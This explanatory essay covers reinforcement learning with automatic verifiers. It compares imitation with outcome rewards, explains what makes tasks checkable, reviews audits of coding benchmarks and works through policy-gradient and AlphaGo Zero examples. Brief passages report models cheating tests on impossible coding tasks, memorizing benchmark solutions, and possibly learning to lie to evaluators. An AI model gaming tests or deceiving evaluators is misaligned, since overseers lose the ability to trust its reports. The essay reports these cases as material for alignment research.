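# Automatic verifiers and the limits of reinforcement learning beyond human knowledge

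## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, the attempt is scored, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The score can come from people or from an automatic verifier, a program that scores attempts without human judgment, such as a proof checker, a test suite or the rules of a game. A score from such a program is called a verifiable reward. During 2025 the companies that build large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, shifted a great deal of effort to training with verifiable rewards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose review of the year appears at length on the blog hsu.cy (2025), called this a major new stage of training and wrote that it used computing power the laboratories had originally intended for pretraining, the stage before it.

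Models improved quickly at mathematics and programming as a result. It is much less clear what the method can do for questions whose answers no program can check, such as whether a company should enter a market, whether a policy is just, or whether a research plan is worth three years of someone's time. On one view, reinforcement learning on outcomes can take an AI system past human competence mainly where a machine can check the result. In other areas, superhuman judgment would have to come from what the model learned in pretraining, and the hard part would be drawing it out.

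### Copying people and scoring results

Pretraining means training a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, before any training on specific tasks. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token the human author wrote. The loss at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A model that gave it 90% has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of about 4.6.

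A model learns a great deal this way, since predicting the next line of a medical case report well requires some grasp of medicine. But the formula has no term for truth, so if a corpus is full of confident mistakes, the best predictor of it will predict those mistakes. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, give a historical example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They suggest that a system that had learned to match the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Copying the experts of either period more faithfully would not have led to the next theory, which people reached by making hypotheses and running experiments.

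After pretraining, developers often train the model on demonstrations, which are good answers written by skilled people. This raises the probability of those answers too, so the model is still learning to imitate people, though more skilled ones.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more or less likely according to a score for the final result, with no score for the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually pure case, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, took a pretrained model, skipped the demonstrations, and had the model write 16 attempts at each question. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one; for programming, the attempt had to pass test cases. Apart from a separate reward for laying out the answer in the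 right format, nothing else counted. The team then turned each attempt's reward *r* into an "advantage":

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, which the team refreshed every 400 steps. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, which is one reason pretraining has to come first.

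Training with an automatic verifier could take a model beyond the people who wrote its training text because the verifier can accept correct answers they did not write. If a mathematician proves a theorem in forty lines and a model finds a six-line proof, imitation learning treats the model's proof as an error because it differs from the mathematician's, while a proof checker accepts both. Guo and colleagues write that a model that replicates human thinking is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". They left out human demonstrations because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would narrow the model's search.

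The score can also come from human opinion, a case that is easy to confuse with the one above. Much of the training that makes chatbots pleasant to use relies on a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to predict how people would rate an answer. The chatbot can try things no person has written, but it is rewarded for them only if the reward model predicts that people would like them. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement". For example, if an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anybody has followed it, good strategies that the expert fails to appreciate get no reward. Silver and Sutton distinguish such judgements from measurements taken after the consequences, and people can provide either. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty has measured an outcome, while an expert who rates the recipe has prejudged it.

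### What a model knows and what it reports

Elicitation means getting a model to use or report what it already knows, rather than teaching it something new. It is a separate problem because pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and a model that does this well can produce an amateur's wrong answer or a specialist's right one. Which one it gives depends on the prompt and later training, so it may give the wrong answer even when it could give the right one.

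Training on human approval can widen this gap. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) raises the possibility that models would learn to lie wherever an evaluator would disapprove of the truth, and proposes extracting answers from a model without human labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes a less sinister possibility, that a superhuman model under human supervision might imitate its supervisors, errors included, and perform at human level. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) starts from the premise that good human supervision of superhuman abilities is difficult or impossible to get, and trains models on labels they generate themselves.

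The border between eliciting and teaching is blurry. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlock it. If they are right, even reinforcement learning with a verifier is partly elicitation, and the difference between mathematics and ethics is that mathematics has a very good tool for eliciting ability.

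### Four meanings of "beyond human"

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy argued that training automates whatever a developer can verify, whereas earlier, hand-written programs automated whatever a programmer could specify. His reason was that a model can practise a task if it is verifiable. Success on other tasks, he wrote, "has to fall out from neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed", or come by "weaker means like imitation". Jason Wei gives a similar rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that the more easily a solution can be verified, the easier it is to train an AI system to find one.

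Both claims are about ease and speed. Karpathy writes that unverifiable tasks "lag by comparison", not that they stop progressing. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, which leaves open how far a model might get on other tasks by a different route. Claiming a limit goes further than claiming a lag, and it requires defining the limit. Karpathy thinks verifiable tasks may progress "beyond the ability of top experts", which is one of several standards that people shift between.

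The lowest bar is to outperform the person who supplied the training examples. A model that learns from a careless annotator's labels and ends up making fewer mistakes than the annotator has gone beyond that human, but this is a modest achievement. Weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels outperforms that supervisor, is an example.

A higher standard is the performance of a typical expert. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes the "Levels of AGI", a scale for comparing AI systems with people, as having thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. Only the lowest threshold corresponds to the typical expert. Guo and colleagues use a similar standard when they report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero far outscored the average human entrant in an American mathematics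 competition. This comparison doesn't show how the model performed against the strongest entrants.

Another standard is the best human expert. Programs have surpassed the best players in chess and Go, and everyone could see this because the programs won. Silver and Sutton point out that human players changed how they play after AlphaZero, a program that learned those games by playing against itself, found new strategies. So a system can be better than every living person and people can still tell that it is.

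In this argument, going beyond human knowledge means being better than anything human judges could recognise as better. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a historical example. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and they gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. If a model had been trained in 1870 on scores from a panel of the leading physicists, the panel would have marked down a correct answer that did without the aether. A bigger panel would not have helped, because its members would have shared the mistake.

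Whether judges could recognise the better answer depends on when they are asked. Physicists two generations later recognised it without difficulty, but training requires the judges to recognise it when they give the score. Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, however and whenever it becomes known. That may happen next week or in thirty-five years, and for some moral questions it may never happen.

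On the three lower standards, human approval can often serve as the verifier, since people can frequently recognize good work that they could not have produced. This holds even for some tasks without clear rules. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them, and they count writing among the fuzzy tasks that people supervise well. Human approval is less reliable on what they call hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. Random errors average out over many raters, but a bias that raters share becomes part of what the model learns to satisfy.

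### The argument in seven steps

With that standard fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Outcome rewards can carry a model past its human teachers. A score for results makes no reference to how a person would have done the task.
2. To go past human judgment in this way, training needs a checker more reliable than human opinion. Otherwise the better answer earns no more than the answer people wrongly prefer.
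3. Only some domains have such a checker. Mathematics, code and games do. Strategy, ethics and much of science do not, or not at the time of training.
4. Substitutes for a checker stop near the limit of human judgment. A reward model learns from people's preferences. A rubric, a written list of criteria against which a judge (usually another model) scores an answer, depends on the criteria its author thought of and on the judge who applies them.
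5. Skill gained on checkable tasks does not carry over far enough to produce superhuman judgment on the others.
6. Therefore superhuman judgment in those other domains must come from pretraining.
7. Elicitation is the bottleneck there.

Step 6 is only the claim that if a model can acquire superhuman judgment about strategy or ethics, that judgment would come from pretraining. This is an odd conclusion for an argument that began by treating imitation as the method with a ceiling. Anyone who accepts the whole argument needs to explain how predicting human text could teach a model something that no human judge knows.

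People who defend parts of this chain disagree about the rest. Guo and colleagues hold a view close to the first four steps. They expect machines to surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex people find it, and they call it an open challenge to extend pure reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing, where a dependable reward is hard to build. Silver and Sutton agree that human raters impose a ceiling, but they dispute the scarcity claimed in step 3 because they think the world is full of usable signals, from heart rates and exam results to carbon dioxide levels. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects step 5. He told the interviewer Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that substantial generalization from verifiable to unverifiable tasks is already visible. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such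 generalization will reach hard-to-supervise tasks. As a remedy, they propose better training proxies (easier-to-score tasks used in training in the hope that the skill carries over) and methods that break a hard judgment into easier ones, rather than pretraining.

The steps also differ in the kind of support they need. The claim that outcome rewards can take a model past its teachers is empirical, and one clear example is enough to establish it. The claim that going "beyond human" requires a checker better than human opinion is mostly conceptual. It nearly follows from the strict sense of the term, because if people cannot recognise the better answer, a score based on their opinion cannot favour it.

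Step 3 is empirical and could become outdated, since somebody may build a verifier next year for a domain that lacks one now. *RLPR* (2025), for instance, describes learning from verifiable rewards as "restricted to domains where robust verifiers are available" and proposes a way to extend it beyond them. For ethics, there is also the more basic conceptual question of whether a correct answer exists for a verifier to check against.

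Steps 4 and 5 are empirical claims about degree. A reward model almost certainly inherits some of its raters' errors, but experiments have to show how far a model can improve against it before those errors dominate. Similarly, hardly anybody thinks there is no transfer, and the dispute is over whether there is enough. Transfer is difficult to measure where it matters most, because a developer who cannot score the hard task cannot score the transfer to it either, as Bowkis and colleagues observe.

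Step 6 is an inference by elimination from a list of four sources of superhuman judgment: verifiable rewards, substitutes for them, transfer from checkable tasks, and pretraining. Another source would break the inference even if every earlier step were true. Two possible sources are rewards that arrive years late and protocols that improve human judgment instead of replacing it.

Step 7 contains two empirical claims, that the pretrained model has the judgment and that eliciting it is the hard part. They are difficult to test separately because, when elicitation fails on a question whose answer nobody can check, the result looks the same whether the model had the better judgment and did not report it or never had it.

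## What makes a task automatically checkable

Step 2 of the argument is that training past human judgment needs a checker more reliable than human opinion, and step 3 is that only some domains have one. Chess has such a checker and ethics doesn't, but most paid work falls somewhere between them. A program can apply the rules to a tax return, but it can't settle whether a dinner was a business expense. Whether a new drug works has a definite answer, but finding it takes years. To test the two steps, we need to ask which features of a task let a program score it, and how far to trust the scores.

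### Checking and solving

For some tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification and gives sudoku as an example. Solving the puzzle means trying many candidate digits, while checking a finished grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works.

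Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following somebody else's data-processing script can take as long as writing a new one. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but learning whether it was good for a general population would take years.

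Wei also points out that people can create the asymmetry by doing some work in advance. With an answer key, a program can mark a competition mathematics problem by comparing two numbers. With a good set of test cases, it can mark a programming exercise without anybody reading the code. Once the key or the tests exist, people can score thousands of attempts automatically with little further effort. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used both answer keys and test cases. Preparation doesn't always cover every correct answer, though. For example, if the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones helps, but a correct name that isn't on it still has to be looked up.

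Training with an answer key rewards only final answers that the key's author already had. A model trained this way can still discover new methods, and it may apply them to problems nobody has solved. Proof checkers and the rules of chess need no key, so training with them can reward a result that is new to everyone.

### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three conditions

Wei breaks checkability down into five properties:

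1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only sorting right from wrong.

A packing puzzle that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on has all five properties. The goal is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A program can confirm that the shapes fit, measure the outer hexagon, and rank any two valid answers by size. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) lack the fifth property because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging the results over many examples, which gives a smooth score for a model, although each attempt still gets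 only a pass or a fail.

Wei defines the first property, objective truth, as agreement, but experts can agree on a mistake, as physicists once did about the aether. Step 2 needs something closer to the fourth property, a score that follows actual quality even when everyone is mistaken about what quality is.

Wei supports his rule by noting that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. He also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens his evidence, because it leaves few popular hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The results show that AI systems can solve checkable tasks but provide much less evidence about how they do on other tasks.

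Karpathy gives three conditions for an environment in which a model can practise a task. It must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. Efficiency roughly covers Wei's speed and scale, but nothing on Wei's list corresponds to resetting, because his properties describe the check rather than the attempt. For example, a company that opens shops in India can measure its profit precisely, but it can't go back and enter the same market again with a different plan.

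Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. Watch time is easy to measure, so a system can become extremely good at increasing it, but it doesn't measure whether viewers are better off. Training against an automatic checker makes a system good at whatever the checker measures, which helps with judgment only if the checker measures what people care about.

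### Why some tasks resist checking

At least four obstacles can keep a program from scoring an answer, and they need different remedies, although people often speak of hard-to-verify tasks as one category.

Some tasks can be checked, but only with a lot of expensive, skilled work. An example is deciding whether a long proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is sound. Money and better tools help, so this category is the most likely to shrink. Sometimes a check could cause the harm it is meant to detect. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI system would misbehave by giving it the chance to do serious damage and watching.

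Some answers can be checked only after a delay, as with the bison diet or next year's inflation rate. Spending more money doesn't shorten the wait, but a developer can sometimes use old questions whose answers are already known.

**Dependence on opinion.** The only instrument is a person's reaction, as with a joke or a picture.

For some tasks, people disagree about what would make an answer right, and even unlimited time and money might not settle the disagreement. Moral questions are the standard example.

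Opinion complicates step 2 because it can be either the outcome itself or a stand-in for it. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham separates internal properties, where the ground truth is human judgment, from external properties, where the ground truth is in the world. If a joke is funny exactly when people find it funny, then their laughter is the outcome, and a model trained on it loses nothing by relying on opinion. The model might end up funnier than any living comedian, but it could not be superhuman in the strict sense, because by this definition a joke cannot be funnier than people find it. Whether a medical treatment works is an external property, so an expert's opinion is only a stand-in for the fact.

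Cunningham links this distinction to effort, treating internal properties as easy to check and external ones as hard. His own examples don't fit the rule perfectly, because his list of easy checks includes the validity of a sudoku solution and the soundness of a formalized proof, neither of which depends on anybody's opinion. These exceptions matter for step 3, since an automatic verifier can take a model past human judgment only where something other than opinion settles the answer and the check is easy enough to run repeatedly. He also puts closely related checks on opposite sides. He counts testing code against a specific test and checking a formalized proof as easy, but checking whether code fulfils its specification or whether a proof written for human readers is sound as hard.

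Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, terms they take from a 2024 essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are near the crisp end, while identifying objects in images and deciding what a research paper implies are near the fuzzy end. Leike describes fuzzy problems in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He says the ground truth is "out there somewhere", but the people doing the training usually don't get it and have to build proxies for it. He gives the example of deciding whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent.

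A task can be easy to supervise even when its criteria are fuzzy. Hardly anybody can write down a rule for what makes a picture contain a bus, yet people label buses very reliably. Precise criteria can also take a lot of work to check, as with a long proof. Training with a verifier is therefore hard for some precise tasks as well as for fuzzy ones, while training with human feedback is hard only where people make systematic errors.

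Some tasks that look crisp also depend on fuzzy judgments. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which AI agents look for situations where another model misbehaves. The task looks crisp because an agent either finds misbehaviour or doesn't, but somebody has to make fuzzy decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did. A lot of scientific work requires similar decisions, which is one reason it is hard to place science as a whole on either side of the line in step 3. Bowkis and colleagues argue that repeated testing corrects errors of judgment well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

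Rating six tasks on Wei's five properties gives a rough picture of where the line falls.

| Task | Agreed truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, once the theorem is stated in formal language | Usually seconds | Yes | Yes | No, valid or invalid |
| Software patch with tests | Mostly, for behaviour the tests cover | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Depends on the tests | Partly, by share of tests passed |
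| Chess move | Yes, through the result of the game | Fast, if programs play the game out | Yes | No for one game, yes over many | Yes, by average result |
| One-year forecast | Yes, if the question is precise | No, a year | Yes, many questions at once | No for one forecast, better over many | Yes, by a scoring formula |
| Company strategy | Partly, since profit is measurable but people dispute the goal and time span | No, years | No, one attempt per company | No, luck and rivals intervene | Partly, with no score for the strategies not tried |
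| Moral verdict | Disputed | Opinions are fast, truth may never arrive | Only for opinions | Unknown without a truth to compare against | Only by opinion |

The ratings are judgment calls, but changing any one of them would not alter the pattern much. The forecast rates well except on time and the luck in any single outcome, so it is closer to chess than to the strategy. The strategy rates poorly on several criteria, so removing one obstacle would leave the others. The moral verdict's problem in the first column affects the rest, because without agreement on what makes a verdict right, nobody can say how noisy a check is.

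### A checker has to withstand every candidate

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people overestimate how often checking a solution is easier than finding one. He thinks many of them get this intuition from the open question in computer science of whether P equals NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check. But this compares checking with solving only among problems that are easy to check, so it is weak evidence that checking is easier in general.

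His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anybody can write one, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. An author can stick to simple programs that he understands, while a verifier has to be right about whatever program it receives. The discussion under the post concludes more generally that checking becomes hard when the verifier must work for every possible input, especially when somebody is searching for inputs that will fool it.

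Some commenters argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. One objection was that reviewers look competent only because nobody expects them to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would agree to review if missing one carried the death penalty. A commenter answered that nobody would write papers either if making a mistake carried the same penalty, and that a meaningful chance of catching errors is enough for delegating work.

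An automatic checker can refuse to judge hard cases. If someone submits a program that doesn't obviously halt, the checker can send it back and ask for a proof, which leaves the work to whoever produced the answer. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes but very hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker no longer has to solve that problem.

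Mathematicians call this kind of supporting evidence a certificate. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes certificates that make it quick to confirm that a number is prime, and others that confirm that the solution to an optimization problem is the best possible. The second kind is surprising, because "best possible" is a claim about every alternative. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each chair and 2 for each stool, and it has to respect two limits:

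chairs + stools ≤ 4 and chairs ≤ 3

Someone claims that 3 chairs and 1 stool, earning 11, is the best plan. As a certificate they supply the multipliers 2 and 1. Twice the first limit plus once the second gives

3 × chairs + 2 × stools ≤ 11

so no plan can earn more than 11, and the checker has established this without trying a single alternative. For a problem with a million variables, the search might need a powerful computer while the check runs on a phone. Certificates aren't always available. It is harder to certify that a problem has no solution than to exhibit one, although for some problems a certificate of that exists too.

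A formal proof checker accepts a statement only if it comes with a complete proof, and rejects everything else, including correct arguments written in prose. It doesn't need to determine whether every mathematical statement is true. Mathematics has a reliable checker because formal proofs put the whole burden on the producer. Software has no format that does as much in practice. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that a security hole is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, and another replied that confirming holes one at a time never establishes that there are none left.

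Wentworth developed this point in a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who, on Wentworth's reading, thinks checking is generally easy. In one example, Wentworth outsources part of an app and receives a large block of code. Stating precisely what the code should do, in a language that a verification tool can read, would take at least as much work as writing the code. In another, he shops for a refrigerator. He can't write a test that would pick out the best one by his own long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. A proof wouldn't help, since he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. One commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a hard-to-check problem in the computer scientist's sense, because nobody can state it as a computational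 problem. That seems correct, and it makes the example more important for step 3, because a certificate can help only when somebody can write down what it has to certify. For a company strategy or a moral verdict, writing that down is a large part of the difficulty.

Reinforcement learning makes the every-candidate problem acute, because training makes more likely whatever the checker accepts. A little arithmetic shows the effect. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct and *f* the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts by mistake, and suppose that it accepts all the correct ones. Then the share of rewarded attempts that are really correct is

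*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If half the attempts are right and the checker passes 1% of the wrong ones, about 99% of the rewards go to correct work. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, the same checker gives about 91% of its rewards to wrong answers. A checker that is good enough for ordinary problems may therefore be nearly useless on problems at the edge of human ability, which are the ones that matter for going beyond it. Wrong attempts that pass are a practical concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases when given impossible coding tasks.

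### Faults in the checkers for code

Code is usually listed with mathematics as a checkable domain, so it is a good place to see how reliable checkers are in practice. In 2026, OpenAI published two audits of coding benchmarks it had recommended.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests determine whether the change works. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. Expert engineers selected the 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, with three people reviewing each one.

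OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six tasks in the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description never mentioned. One such task was to fix a diagram-drawing tool that ignored a certain kind of annotation in the code. The original developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests loaded that function by name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original developer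 had fixed at the same time.

The narrow tests matter for step 1. An automatic verifier is supposed to accept any solution that works, so that a model doesn't have to copy people. A test that requires a particular function name instead rewards the model for copying one programmer's choice.

It also rewards memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training.

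The audit could hardly have found the opposite fault, tests that let wrong solutions through, because it covered only tasks that a model often failed, which would exclude most tasks with lenient tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that fault in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the total at roughly 30% and withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents gave this as the main problem for only 4.1%.

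In the eight months before the audit, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken and a model fails only about 20% of all tasks, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be good solutions that passed despite a faulty test. Others are probably incomplete fixes, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

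These benchmarks evaluate models, and the verifiers that companies use in training may be better or worse. But OpenAI attributes the problem to developers writing the tests to confirm one specific change, not to define what counts as a correct solution. Any training set built from the same kind of material would tend to have the same problem. Step 3 therefore needs narrower wording for code. Tests are excellent at checking the behaviour that somebody thought to test, but the rest depends on the judgment of the people who wrote the tests.

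### Whether the obstacle is the task or the model

Some tasks may look uncheckable only because current models are bad at them. In the simplest case, a checker exists but the model produces no correct answers for it to accept. In DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its attempts fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of the 16 will succeed only about 1.6% of the time. At a 5% chance, that rises to about 56%. A small improvement in the model can therefore make a task useful for training, even though the checker hasn't changed.

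Partial credit helps only once a model can get some parts of a task right. A developer who wants a model to reproduce a published experiment could give a point for each component the model builds correctly. If every attempt gets every component wrong, all of them score zero, and the task may seem impossible to grade. Once attempts contain some correct components, the same list separates better attempts from worse ones.

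Stronger models also make better checkers. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) notes that when a language model writes many unit tests (tests of single parts of a program), people can check even large systems almost automatically, at least to some extent. OpenAI writes that AI agents can inspect prompts, tests and attempts in depth, which lets it find benchmark flaws that would recently have been impractical to find at scale. Cunningham predicts that documents of all kinds will come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified, such as whether a legal memo's citations are accurate or whether a tax return follows each rule. Breaking a judgment into such pieces makes more of it checkable. But the checklist misses any property nobody listed, and for an item like "the central idea is novel", the model's verdict is an opinion.

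So better models are likely to make checking less expensive, but to help much less with the other obstacles. They can't make next year's inflation figure available sooner or get people to agree on what a company or a society should want.

Tasks can also become harder to check as models improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen in alignment research as AI agents produce more complex work, such as more elaborate experiments, that is harder for reviewers to evaluate. Leike makes a similar point about fuzzy tasks in general. Developers can currently pay a lot of people to answer the questions because they aren't too hard, but he expects this to stop working eventually. Human raters who can check a task adequately today may no longer be able to once the model's answers become too good, or too subtly wrong, for them to tell apart.

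## How outcome rewards take a model past its human teachers

Outcome rewards can make a model better than the people who taught it. The formula behind this training explains why, and a game with only three moves shows how the method works and how it can miss a better move entirely.

### The objective and a three-move game

Outcome-based reinforcement learning tries to raise one number, the average reward:

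*J*(θ) = E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ], where *x* comes from *D* and *y* comes from π(· | *x*; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and *x* for a question or game position from the training collection *D*. The model's whole attempt is *y*, and π(*y* | *x*; θ) is the probability that the model produces *y* when given *x*. The reward *r* might be 1 if a verifier accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. E means the average over many draws. With these rewards, *J* is the model's success rate on a single try.

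Training changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that raises *J* fastest. Mathematicians call this direction the gradient and write it ∇:

∇*J* = E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*; θ) ]

The factor ∇ log π(*y* | *x*; θ) is the change in the weights that would make attempt *y* more likely. The training program samples attempts, works out the change that favours each one, multiplies it by that attempt's reward and averages the results. Researchers call this the policy gradient, because "policy" is their word for how a model chooses what to do. The formula uses only the value of the reward, so the reward can come from a proof checker or the rules of a game. In practice, developers first subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward, as DeepSeek's advantage formula does. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

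Imitation learning has almost the same gradient, E[ ∇ log π(*y* | *x*; θ) ], but the attempts come from people and the formula has no reward term. Imitation strengthens whatever people do, in proportion to how often they do it.

Suppose a player can choose between moves A, B and C, whose true win rates are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40. Human players choose A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%. A model that imitates them perfectly has a win rate of

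0.70 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.485

More records of human games would only make the model surer of the same proportions.

The model is then trained from that starting point on outcome rewards, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The simplest kind of model keeps one adjustable score per move and plays each move with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For this model, the policy gradient for each score is the move's probability multiplied by how far its win rate is above the current average of 0.485.

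| Move | Share of play | Win rate | Win rate minus average | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.015 | +0.0105 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.065 | +0.0065 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.085 | −0.0170 |

B is the better move, but the first update increases A's share of play more than twenty times as much as B's. The model plays A seven times as often, so A receives more of the credit.

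But the average rises from 0.485 as the model plays C less often, and it passes 0.50 once the model plays B more than twice as often as C. From then on A is below average, so each update makes A less likely and only B more likely. With small steps and enough games, the model ends up playing B almost every time and winning about 55% of its games, even though nobody told it that B was better and most of its teachers would have chosen A.

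Real training estimates these averages from samples, so a move the model doesn't sample gets no credit. In a group of 16 games, the chance that B never comes up is 0.9^16, or about 18.5%. If the model never plays B, B's share is zero and so is the push on its score, whatever its win rate. Training then settles on A, with a win rate of 0.50. This still beats imitation, but the model never learns the best move. A language model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect.

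### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest real case is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human teachers. When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program, they said the motive was that human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the design. A single neural network reads the board and outputs a probability *p* for every move and a forecast *v*, between −1 and +1, of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step, a simulation picks the move with the highest score. The score is the average forecast from earlier simulations that tried the move, plus a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher *p* and shrinks each time a simulation tries the move. The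 program then forms a new set of probabilities, *s*, which are higher for moves the simulations tried more often. Using *s* usually picks stronger moves than using the network alone.

The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

(*z* − *v*)² − *s* · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

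The term (*z* − *v*)² penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner. The term −*s* · log *p* pulls the network's choices towards those made by the search. The last term keeps the weights small, which helps prevent the network from fitting noise in the data. So AlphaGo Zero learns partly by imitating its own search, and the results of actual games correct its forecasts.

Training could start from random play because every finished game has a winner and a loser, so even very bad play produces a signal. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player. A language model attempting mathematics problems has neither advantage and learns nothing until an attempt succeeds.

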